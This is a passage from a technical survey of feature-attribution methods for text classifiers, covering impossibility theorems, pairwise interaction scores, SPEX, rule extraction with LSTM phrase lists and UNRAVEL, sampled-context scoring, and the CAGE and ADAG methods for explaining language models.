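The number of unknown outputs grows quickly with the length of the text. For a text of m words, the original output and the leave-one-out scores together determine the output for only m + 1 of the 2^m possible versions. That leaves one output unknown for two words, 1,013 for ten and 1,048,555 for twenty.

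Looking at more versions doesn't solve this if the method still returns one number per word. SHAP uses all 2^m outputs, but it reduces them to m weighted sums, and many different sets of outputs have the same sums. Real networks don't produce every conceivable set of outputs, so fewer rules are possible in practice, but an analyst needs information beyond the scores to know which ones.

Readers tend to infer a rule from the scores by assuming that the scores are additive. For A, this means starting from the logit of 2 for "not good" and subtracting each missing word's leave-one-out score, which gives 4n + 2g − 4. This is B, so someone who reads A's saliency map as a weighted sum reconstructs the wrong classifier. The reconstruction is correct when one word is missing, because the scores were computed from those texts, and first fails when both are missing.

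Feng and colleagues also warn against this reading, but they make an exception for a deep averaging network, which averages the embeddings of all the words. Even this network is only partly additive, because it passes the average through further non-linear layers.

The additive reading is also common outside language research. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several misreadings from published applied papers, including the claim that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's score. The claim is true of B in any text. In A, however, integrated gradients gives "good" a score of 0, even though removing the word has an effect.

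Some rules depend on more than which words are present. In the ordered-pair shortcut, the order of two planted words sets the label, and even a perfect ranking of those words leaves this out. The classifier's outputs for all 2^m versions of a text that deletion can produce would not reveal it, because deleting words never swaps the ones that remain. The analyst has to swap the two words and run the classifier again.

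Bastings and colleagues mention two other rules of this kind. A word might indicate a class only if it occurs exactly three times, or two words might do so only if they are within five tokens of each other. A saliency map could highlight the right words in both cases without showing the count or the distance.

### Impossibility theorems

The examples so far are small and invented, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general negative result for methods that are complete and linear. If the baseline consists of several inputs, completeness uses the average of their outputs. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, the method gives each feature the score that its own function would get alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

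The theorem is about a user who wants to know how the output changes when one feature moves a limited distance from its actual value. The user has two hypotheses, for example that the output rises with the feature or that it falls, and chooses between them by looking only at the scores. Specificity is the probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Both refer to the worst case over all the models that fit the hypothesis. The theorem states that

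specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for each, which also adds up to 1, so in the worst case the scores are no better than guessing. The proof needs two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its actual value, and at least part of the baseline lies outside the range that the user is asking about.
- The model could be any member of a rich class of functions. The class must include functions that behave as hypothesised near the input and consist of two linear pieces elsewhere. Networks of reasonable size with ReLU units, which output max(0, x), meet this condition.

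The proof leaves the model unchanged near the input and changes it farther away until it gives the desired score. In an example with one feature, the input is 1 and the baseline is 0, so completeness requires the score to be f(1) − f(0). One model is f(x) = x. Another rises linearly from 0 at x = 0 to 1.2 at x = 0.8, then falls linearly through 1 at x = 1. Both models give the feature a score of 1, but increasing the feature slightly from 1 raises the output of the first model and lowers that of the second.

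The plain gradient at x = 1 is 1 for the first model and −1 for the second, so it gives the correct answer to this question. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always shows whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature. They conclude that complete and linear methods can be less reliable than this simpler method, because their scores also depend on how the model behaves at the baseline, far from the input.

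The theorem describes the worst case, so it does not show that the scores are misleading for most real models. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks trained on five sets of tabular data and three sets of images. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and used the scores to predict whether the output would rise or fall and whether it was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

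Bilodeau and colleagues did not test any text classifiers, and their theorem doesn't carry over directly to words, because a word can't increase by 10%. They say the proof would extend to features with more than a few distinct values, but a word that is either present or absent has only two. If a text has a single word and the baseline is the empty text, completeness makes the score equal to the effect of removing the word. The theorem can apply to the entries of an embedding, which are continuous, but few people want to know what happens when one entry changes slightly. For whole words, the difficulty comes from interactions, as with A and C.

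*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) extends the negative results to plain gradients. The paper calls an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions the model could be, measured by how well functions in that set can fit random labels. If we know only that the model is a differentiable function, its gradient at one input is not informative. It becomes informative if we also know that the model's slope and curvature are small, or if the explanation is guaranteed to hold throughout a region around the input. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees in general, but informative for shallow ones.

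This is consistent with the earlier result in favour of gradients. A gradient correctly predicts the effect of a tiny change, but if the model is flexible enough, its output could be anything a short distance away. Günther and colleagues conclude that such explanations provide no tangible information about a complex model, which is too strong if it includes narrow questions about one input. For example, a leave-one-out score of 4 for "not" still means that the logit falls by 4 when this word is removed from this text.

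Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the exact question first, then running the model as many times as needed to answer it. In their example, finding out whether a model responds to a ten-pixel watermark takes about 20,000 runs for a sensitivity of over 90%. Questions about particular words often take far fewer runs. To find out whether "good" counts as praise without "not", an analyst can delete "not" from the review, then delete "good" as well, and compare the two outputs.

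### Scores for pairs of words

A pairwise interaction score makes this comparison systematically. It is the shift in one word's leave-one-out score that input reduction can cause by deleting another word:

I(i, j) = f(x) − f(x − i) − f(x − j) + f(x − i − j)

For "not good", the scores are:

- A: 2 − (−2) − 0 + 0 = 4
- B: 2 − (−2) − 0 + (−4) = 0

For A, the effect of "good" is +2 with "not" and −2 without it, and the score of 4 is the difference. For B, the score is 0 because neither word changes the effect of the other.

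*Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2019) defines an interaction as the importance of a phrase minus the importance of its parts, and requires the parts to be measured independently of each other. In A, the whole phrase raises the logit by 2 from the empty text, while "not" alone adds 0 and "good" alone adds −2, so the interaction is 2 − (0 − 2) = 4, as before. Subtracting the leave-one-out scores instead gives 2 − (4 + 2) = −4, which has the wrong sign because each of those scores already includes the effect of the other word.

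The other words in a real sentence can also affect the result. Jin and colleagues therefore replace the words around a phrase with samples from a language model, measure the effect of masking the phrase in each new context, and average the results. The score then measures the phrase's effect more generally, but no longer shows exactly what happened in one particular review.

#### Interactions from gradients

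*Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) introduces Integrated Hessians, which computes interactions by applying integrated gradients twice. A word's score is itself a function of the input, so the second application can measure how much another word contributed to that score. Integrated Hessians can distinguish cases that integrated gradients cannot. For example, a network might have a high output when exactly one of two features is on. With a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients gives both features a score of 0 whether both are on or both are off. Integrated Hessians shows a negative interaction between them when both are on.

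Janizek and colleagues compared two sentiment classifiers on the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT predicted "positive" with 98.2% confidence and had a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". A simpler convolutional network predicted "negative" with 97.6% confidence, and its interactions were mostly negative, including those between "movie" and "not" and between "movie" and "bad". This fits the idea that only DistilBERT handled the negation, although one sentence can't show how either network handles negation in general.

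Different interaction scores can disagree about the size of an interaction. For A, Integrated Hessians gives the pair a score of 1 in each direction, and it gives "not" a separate effect of 1 and "good" a separate effect of −1. These four scores add up to 2, the difference between the logits for "not good" and the empty text. But "not" has no effect on its own in A, so its separate effect of 1 must come from the interaction. The method detects the interaction but doesn't completely separate it from the effects of the single words.

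A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, and the method would find no interactions. Janizek and colleagues solve this by replacing each ReLU with a smooth approximation when they compute the scores, without retraining the network.

#### What pairs cost and what they miss

Scoring every pair of words by deletion takes one run for the full text, one for each word and one for each pair. That is 211 runs for a 20-word text. For a 300-word text, it is 45,151 runs, compared with 301 for leave-one-out, and the analyst then has 44,850 interaction scores to interpret.

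Adding the scores for deleting pairs of words still doesn't determine the rule. A term such as (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c) is zero unless all three words are missing, so adding it to a classifier changes no single or pairwise deletion score for the full text. The scores also apply only to this text. As with "not a bad film", we need another text to tell whether the classifier is using a general rule about "not" or responding to a stock phrase.

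Testing every combination larger than a pair is rarely practical, since 300 words form more than 4 million triples. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) avoids listing them all by assuming that only a few combinations matter. It uses a Fourier transform, which expresses the outputs for all 2^m masked versions of an m-word text as 2^m coefficients, one for each set of words. For two words, the coefficient of the pair is a quarter of the interaction, so it is 1 in A and 0 in B. If most coefficients are close to zero, the method can find the large ones from a carefully chosen sample of masked texts.

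In "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score single words give positive scores to "never" and "fails", while SPEX identifies the two as a double negative. Kang and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini on a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. The model answered incorrectly 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the two occurrences of "trolley" the most negative scores, whereas SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and the two occurrences of "trolley". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model is overfitted to the original problem. The interaction supports this explanation better than the single-word scores do, but rewording the question without these four words would test it more directly.

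The usual test of the scores is how well they predict the model's output on randomly masked texts, measured by R². An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average output. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) report in *ProxySPEX* that SHAP's R² is below 0. A linear model fitted to the masked texts does better, but it stops improving as the number of texts grows, while a model with interactions keeps improving. This is evidence that the additive reading fails for real classifiers as well as for A, although SHAP was designed to divide up one output, not to predict thousands of others.

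SPEX assumes that few combinations of words matter, and it needs about 20,000 runs for an input of 100 words. The method of Butler and colleagues needs about a tenth as many, because they also assume that when several words interact strongly, smaller groups of the same words do too. Both assumptions held reasonably well in their tests, but neither follows from the scores. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail if many combinations matter.

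The results are also hard to read. Butler and colleagues needed about 200 coefficients to represent a sentiment classifier's behaviour on a single film review of 256 to 512 words. Kang and colleagues compared the interactions SPEX found with the sentences people had marked as necessary to answer a question, and the two agreed well. But *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that these annotations are a flat set that doesn't show how the marked parts combine. The agreement shows that SPEX found relevant material, but not that a person would recognise the combinations as reasons.

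## Extracting rules and patterns from the scores

To derive a rule from scores, an analyst needs to know how the classifier behaves on other texts. Most methods therefore collect scores from thousands of texts and look for words or phrases that repeatedly score highly. They produce ranked lists of phrases, if-then rules or, more recently, descriptions written by a language model.

### Phrases that score highly wherever they occur

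Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, turned LSTM classifiers into lists of phrases. Their word scores multiply instead of adding up. Each word gets a factor for each class, and the product of all the factors in a text is the exponential of that class's logit, so a factor of 1 means that the word made no difference. An LSTM updates an internal vector, the cell, at every word. The factor measures what a word's update contributed to the final vector, allowing for what the network later forgot. The procedure has four steps:

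1. Find strings of consecutive words whose factors all exceed 1.1.
2. For each string and class, multiply the factors of its words, and average the products over all the places where the string occurs.
3. Divide the average for one class by the average for the other. The larger of the two possible ratios is the phrase's score, and it also settles which class the phrase indicates.
4. Sort the phrases by score. To classify a text, go down the list until a phrase matches, and return its class.

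For example, if the words of "hidden gem" had factors of 1.5 and 1.2 for "positive" and 0.8 and 0.9 for "negative", the products would be 1.8 and 0.72, and the phrase would score 1.8 / 0.72 = 2.5 for "positive". The phrases found in Yelp reviews include "never go back there" and "not worth the money", which keep a negation together with the words it applies to.

Murdoch and Szlam tested the lists on Yelp reviews, film-review sentences (SST) and questions about films (WikiMovies). For the questions, a pattern could include a placeholder for any name, as in "written by" followed by a name. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The cell-difference scores are a simpler version that doesn't account for information the network later discards.

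| Dataset | LSTM | Phrases from main scores | Phrases from cell-difference scores | Phrases from gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 95.3 | 86.5 | 81.2 | 65.0 |
| SST | 87.3 | 76.2 | 77.4 | 68.0 |
| WikiMovies | 80.1 | 74.3 | 69.4 | 57.4 |

Gradients did worst on all three. Murdoch and Szlam describe these scores as the norm of the gradient, which has no sign, so part of the gap may come from using the norm rather than from gradients in general.

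The figures measure how often each list was correct, not how often it agreed with the LSTM. On Yelp, the LSTM was wrong on 4.7% of the reviews and the best list on 13.5%. The two would disagree on 8.8% of the reviews if the list repeated all of the LSTM's mistakes, and on 18.2% if they never made the same mistake. The list's fidelity is therefore between 81.8% and 91.2%.

Many of the errors occur because the first matching phrase determines the label. "Gets the job done" is listed as praise, so the list misclassified "Still, it gets the job done — a sleepy afternoon rental" as positive, while the LSTM correctly classified it as negative. Similarly, "mess" outweighed everything else in a sentence that praised a "gorgeous, mind-blowing, breath-taking mess". The phrases are reasonable, but the list can't represent how one phrase changes the effect of another.

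### UNRAVEL and its decision lists

Sushil and colleagues designed their pipeline, UNRAVEL, to produce rules that combine several phrases. The phrases are skipgrams, sequences of words that keep their original order but may leave out words in between. A skipgram in UNRAVEL has one to four tokens and skips at most two, so "no signs of infection" contains the skipgram "no infection". The pipeline works as follows:

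1. Score every word in the training texts by gradient-times-input, for the class that the network predicts.
2. Score each skipgram by the mean of its words' scores.
3. Keep the 50 skipgrams with the largest absolute scores in each text. From these, keep the 5,000 with the largest totals over the whole training set.
4. Replace each score with one of five levels: ++ and + for high and low positive scores, −− and − for high and low negative ones, and 0 if the skipgram is absent from the text.
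5. Give the levels and the network's predictions to PART, a program that learns a decision list. This is a sequence of if-then rules in which the first rule that fits a text gives its class.
6. Measure fidelity on test texts that PART has not seen.

Sushil and colleagues measure fidelity by the F1 score between the rules' output and the network's output, averaged over the classes.

Their artificial hospital documents make it possible to compare the rules with a known answer. Of the 70,000 documents, 50,000 contain a sentence about an infection, one sentence about each of six signs of inflammation and ten unrelated sentences. The other 20,000 consist only of unrelated sentences. For the most accurate network, one rule predicts "septic" under these conditions, regrouped here by level:

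| Level | Skipgrams |
|---|---|
| ++ | "infection", "hyperglycemia", "altered" |
| 0 (absent) | "no infection", "no infection in the", "evidence infection", "to exclude" |

The rule fits 17,466 training documents, and the network predicted "septic" for all of them. It resembles the rule that Sushil and colleagues used to label the documents, which requires an infection and at least two signs of inflammation without negation. "Altered" comes from "altered mental status", one of the six signs. But the six signs form 15 possible pairs, and this rule covers only one.

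The rules also depend on their order. Another rule predicts "non-septic" if five terms, including "meningitis" and "urinary tract", are absent. Sushil and colleagues say each rule makes sense independently of the order, but they explain this one by noting that an earlier rule had already dealt with many documents that mention infections.

### What UNRAVEL's fidelity shows

For comparison, Sushil and colleagues also ran PART without gradients, recording only whether each of the most frequent skipgrams was present. On the film reviews, they compared UNRAVEL with Anchors, a method that looks for a few words whose presence almost guarantees a prediction, whatever the rest of the text contains.

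| Texts | UNRAVEL: fidelity (%) | UNRAVEL: rules | Comparison | Fidelity (%) | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial documents, most accurate network | 98.9 | 32 | No gradients | 75.7 | 63 |
| Artificial documents, a smaller network | 99.97 | 2 | No gradients | 83.2 | 26 |
| Hospital discharge notes | 97.9 | 16 | No gradients | 61.7 | 825 |
| Other hospital notes | 77.3 | 196 | No gradients | Did not finish | |
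| Film reviews (SST-2) | 80.2 | 87 | Anchors | 70.3 | 10 |

Sushil and colleagues conclude that gradients give the rule learner a useful extra cue and lead to more faithful rules. But the condition "infection = ++" refers to the network's own gradients, so nobody can check it by reading the document. Checking it requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, and the forward pass already produces the prediction. The version without gradients has a harder task because it has to predict the network's output from the text alone.

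The scores may even reveal the prediction, because UNRAVEL scores each word for the class that the network predicted. With two classes, the probability of "non-septic" is 1 minus the probability of "septic", so a word's gradient for one class is the negative of its gradient for the other. Suppose "hyperglycemia" always raises the probability of "septic" a little. If the scores are based on probabilities, its score is positive whenever the network predicts "septic" and negative whenever it predicts "non-septic". The sign of this score then reveals the prediction in every document that contains the word, however little the word contributed to it.

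This could explain how two rules reached 99.97% fidelity even though the true rule involves 15 pairs of signs. "Hyperglycemia" appears in all 50,000 documents with medical keywords, so a list would need only two rules if it predicted "septic" when that word had a positive score and "non-septic" otherwise. The same effect would help less with film reviews, because short sentences on different subjects share few skipgrams.

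It also changes what the rules mean. One rule for film reviews predicts "negative" if the question mark scores ++, and it is right 81 times out of 82. The rule covers only reviews in which a question mark strongly supported the prediction, so it doesn't show that the network usually treats question marks as criticism.

Two further tests would separate these effects. The first would score every document for the same class, such as "septic", so that the signs don't change with the prediction. The second would give PART the same 5,000 skipgrams, but only as present or absent, to show how much the gradients help to choose the phrases. Sushil and colleagues' comparison changes both the choice of skipgrams and the information about each one, so it doesn't show which change raised the fidelity.

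#### Single words and negation

Sushil and colleagues also ran UNRAVEL with single words instead of skipgrams. On the artificial documents, this barely changed fidelity for any of the four networks. For the most accurate network, fidelity was 98.8% with single words and 98.9% with skipgrams, and the number of rules fell from 32 to 23. One of the 23 rules predicts "non-septic" if "no" scores ++, "mental" scores − and both "urinary" and "bacterial" are absent. It is right for 1,277 of 1,345 documents, but it doesn't show what "no" negates. Sushil and colleagues therefore prefer skipgrams because they make the rules easier to interpret.

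The score of the skipgram "no infection" is the average of the scores of "no" and "infection", so it doesn't measure whether "no" reverses the effect of "infection". The skipgram adds only the information that the two words occur close together in this order. In "no evidence of bacterial infection", three words separate them, so UNRAVEL would not form the skipgram.

#### Real notes and film reviews

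The first rule for the discharge notes predicts "septic" if "sepsis major surgical" scores ++, and it is right for all 209 documents it fits. A later condition includes "complaint : sepsis". The network had apparently learned to detect the diagnosis in the patient's chief complaint, just before the next heading. This is plausible, because 70% of the septic patients' discharge notes mention sepsis and only 13% of the others do. Sushil and colleagues suggest removing such mentions before training a new network. Gradients probably helped to find this telling phrase among a vocabulary of almost 230,000 words.

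Without the discharge notes, the task is harder, and the network's F1 score for septic patients was only 0.27. Reaching a fidelity of 77.3% took 196 rules, many of which rule out sepsis when terms such as "pyelonephritis" are absent. A person can check one such rule but would struggle to check all of them.

On SST-2, Anchors had lower fidelity than UNRAVEL, at 70.3%, with far fewer rules. Its ten rules are all single words, including "the" for "negative" and "a" and "no" for "positive". These rules explain nothing about sentiment, and it isn't obvious how they could reach that fidelity. UNRAVEL's rules use words such as "dull", "worst" and "too". However, the 10-point difference in fidelity is between UNRAVEL's 87 rules, which have access to the gradients, and Anchors' ten, which don't. As a classifier, UNRAVEL's list was 71% accurate, compared with 84.1% for the network, which has to run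 before anyone can apply the list.

### Scoring a phrase in sampled contexts

Both methods use the scores that words receive in particular texts. A phrase that appears only once or twice may score highly because of the words around it, and averaging over so few occurrences doesn't help. Jin and colleagues' Sampling and Occlusion (SOC) method avoids this problem by replacing up to ten neighbouring words and averaging the effect of masking the phrase over 20 samples. For "very" in "the film is very interesting", SOC would try other words around "very", so a high score would no longer depend on "interesting". Each sample needs one run with the phrase and one without it, so a phrase takes 40 runs. A 20-word sentence has 210 phrases of consecutive words, so scoring them all would take 8,400 runs.

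Jin and colleagues compared the scores of phrases in SST-2 with people's sentiment ratings of the same phrases. For a BERT classifier, the correlation was 0.66 with SOC, which samples contexts from a language model, and 0.41 when they masked the phrase only in its original sentence. When they took contexts from the training data instead, it was 0.47, because many long phrases occur there only once. But these correlations measure how plausible the scores are. If the classifier misunderstands a phrase, a faithful score should differ from people's rating of it.

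Jin and colleagues find patterns by combining these scores with a clustering procedure that merges neighbouring words into progressively longer phrases, which avoids scoring every possible phrase. They then keep the phrases that score above a threshold. They applied a related method to an LSTM that identifies relationships between people. This method samples contexts in the same way but follows a phrase's contribution through the network's layers. From a sentence that the LSTM labelled as describing siblings, they extracted the pattern "a sister," followed by a person's name.

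This is close to the kind of rule a reader wants, and the sampled contexts are some evidence that it holds beyond one sentence. However, it is a single example, and Jin and colleagues don't report how often the LSTM predicts "siblings" when the pattern occurs. This would be easy to measure by inserting the pattern into new sentences and counting those predictions.

### Patterns across a whole collection

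*Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier* (Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues, 2025) uses scores to find out why a classifier fails rather than to imitate it. The classifier is a network that assigns codes to reports on cancer samples, including a code for one of 599 tissue types. It has an extra output that lets it abstain, and the researchers trained it to be at least 97% accurate on the reports it classifies. For tissue type, it abstained on 78.5% of the reports.

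They analysed about 13,000 reports, taking up to 1,000 for each combination of correct and predicted class so that common cancers would not dominate. The procedure has four steps:

1. Score every word by gradient-times-input, after subtracting the average embedding from the word's own.
2. Add up the scores of a word that occurs several times in a report. This gives a table with a row for each report and a column for each word.
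3. Drop the words whose absolute scores add up to less than a threshold over all the reports.
4. Apply principal component analysis, which finds the few directions in which the rows vary most, and plot each report along the first two.

Gradients were fast enough to make this practical. Scoring 1,000 reports with them took about 50 minutes, whereas LIME would have taken about 80 hours because it needed 50,000 altered copies of each report to give stable results.

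In the plot for lung cancer, most reports lie along narrow rays from the centre. The reports on each ray name only one cancer type, such as "squamous", while reports that also name another type lie next to the rays. The researchers use these positions to sort the errors. If a misclassified report is on a ray, its text supports the prediction, and they suspect that the label is wrong or comes from another document. If it is beside a ray, they attribute the error to conflicting evidence. They read all 29 reports that the network had misclassified as squamous cell carcinoma and found that the texts fitted this interpretation.

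They also attribute errors to reports that contain too little information and to classes that overlap. For example, squamous cell carcinoma is a kind of non-small cell carcinoma, but the network has to treat the two as alternatives. The network also correctly classified many breast cancer reports as ductal carcinoma although none of the key terms appeared in them. Ductal carcinoma is a good guess even without any evidence, because it makes up 73% of the breast cancer reports.

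People identified the categories by looking at the plot. Adding up the scores of single words also loses the connection between "non" and "small". In the plot, non-small cell carcinoma partly appears as an offshoot of small cell carcinoma, a different disease, and Dhaubhadel and colleagues give the shared word "small" as a possible reason. Each word's score refers to the predicted class, as in UNRAVEL, so reports with different predictions would tend to separate in the plot even if they contained the same words.

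Dhaubhadel and colleagues propose leaving out reports with doubtful labels and reducing the penalty for confusing related classes. They have not yet shown that either change improves the network.

### Linking the steps of a model's reasoning

A language model that reasons before it answers produces intermediate statements, which could serve as part of an explanation. The usual scores for the answer miss these statements if they cover only the prompt. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, score the influence of every earlier sentence on every later one. Their method, CAGE, sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that the influences on each generated sentence sum to 1. It then traces the influence back to the prompt through all the sentences in between.

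Suppose a prompt has sentences P1 and P2, and the model writes one step of reasoning before the answer. The step gets 0.75 of its influence from P1 and 0.25 from P2. The answer gets 0.6 from the step, 0.4 from P2 and nothing directly from P1. Including the influence that passes through the step gives P1 a total score of 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 and P2 a total score of 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.55, whereas direct influence alone makes P1 look irrelevant. In general, if A is the matrix of direct influences and I is the identity matrix, the total influence is A(I − A)⁻¹, which adds up the paths of every length.

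Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and five ways of computing the direct scores. In one test, on arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences added, they counted how many relevant sentences received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the score. CAGE did better than direct influence in 17 of 20 comparisons. For example, with scores from deleting sentences, the result for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 0.230 to 0.425. Part of this gain may come from the measure, since it is higher when scores are spread evenly and CAGE averages over several sets of scores. CAGE also did better in all 80 deletion tests in the main comparison, by an average of 11% on two datasets and 16% on the third.

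Unlike a saliency map, the graph shows which sentences led to which, but not how. It looks the same whether a step of reasoning needs both P1 and P2 or either would have been enough. A sentence that counted against the answer disappears because its score becomes zero. Walker and Ewetz describe CAGE as an abstraction rather than a direct interpretation of what the model computes.

### Descriptions written by a language model

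Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, leave the final step, from numbers to words, to language models. They score the neurons inside a model, the single units of its layers, instead of only the words of its input. ADAG works in four steps:

1. Score each neuron by its activation times the gradient of the output, and keep those above a threshold.
2. For each remaining neuron, compute how much every input token contributed to its activation and how much the neuron contributed to each likely next token.
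3. Group neurons with similar results into clusters.
4. Have one language model describe each cluster, and have another predict the scores from the description alone. Keep the description whose predictions correlate best with the real scores.

The last step measures how good a description is, because scores are hard to predict from a vague or wrong one. To describe what a cluster responds to, the first language model is given texts in which only the tokens above a cut-off are highlighted. Arora and colleagues tested two kinds of cut-off, each at five settings. The best was the strictest percentile that still highlighted at least one piece of text. They chose the cut-off by how well the resulting descriptions worked, which is a better justification than most saliency-map thresholds have.

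They compared the descriptions with a human expert's for eight groups of neurons in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The groups came from an earlier study of the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For what the neurons respond to, the average correlation was 0.774 for the language model and 0.779 for the expert. For their effect on the output, it was 0.812 for the language model and 0.648 for the expert. But the language model's figures are for the best of 20 attempts, a considerable advantage given that 20 attempts also gave much better results than 5 in the test of cut-offs. The correlations also use the same texts from which the language model wrote its descriptions, so they don't show how well the descriptions fit new texts.

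Arora and colleagues got stronger evidence by switching the clusters off. The model normally answers "Austin" with a probability of 96.5%. Without the neurons in a cluster labelled "Dallas Texas", that probability fell to 52.7%, and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. Without a cluster labelled "capital city first token", the answer became "Texas", with a probability of 93.4%. These results fit a two-step process in which the model first finds the state and then its capital. Researchers had already found this process by studying the same question by hand, so it was a good test case but not a discovery. Switching off most of the other clusters one at a time made little difference.

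### What people still choose by hand

Arora and colleagues call ADAG fully automated, but they chose the number of clusters themselves, using 64 for the questions about capitals. Every method here requires choices like this, although the researchers tested some of those choices against alternatives.

| Method | Tested against alternatives | Set by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases from LSTMs | Three kinds of word score | The cut-off of 1.1 |
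| UNRAVEL | Ways of reducing a gradient to one number; single words | Length and gaps of skipgrams; 50 per text and 5,000 overall; five levels |
| Sampled contexts | Number of samples; number of neighbouring words replaced | The threshold for a pattern |
| Cancer reports | Gradient-times-input and LIME | The threshold for words; the names of the error types |
| CAGE | Dropping negative scores; rescaling | Sentences as the unit; the cut-off for showing a link |
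| ADAG | The cut-off for highlighting; ways of clustering | The number of clusters; the threshold for neurons |

Some of these choices limit the kinds of statements a method can produce. UNRAVEL's rules can combine words from anywhere in a text, but they can't express the order of two words that are ten words apart. CAGE can't pick out a single word when its unit is the sentence. Other choices, such as UNRAVEL's five levels, are ordinary settings that researchers could choose by fidelity on validation texts. For UNRAVEL, they would first have to score every text for the same class. Otherwise, they would select the settings that revealed the most about the prediction.
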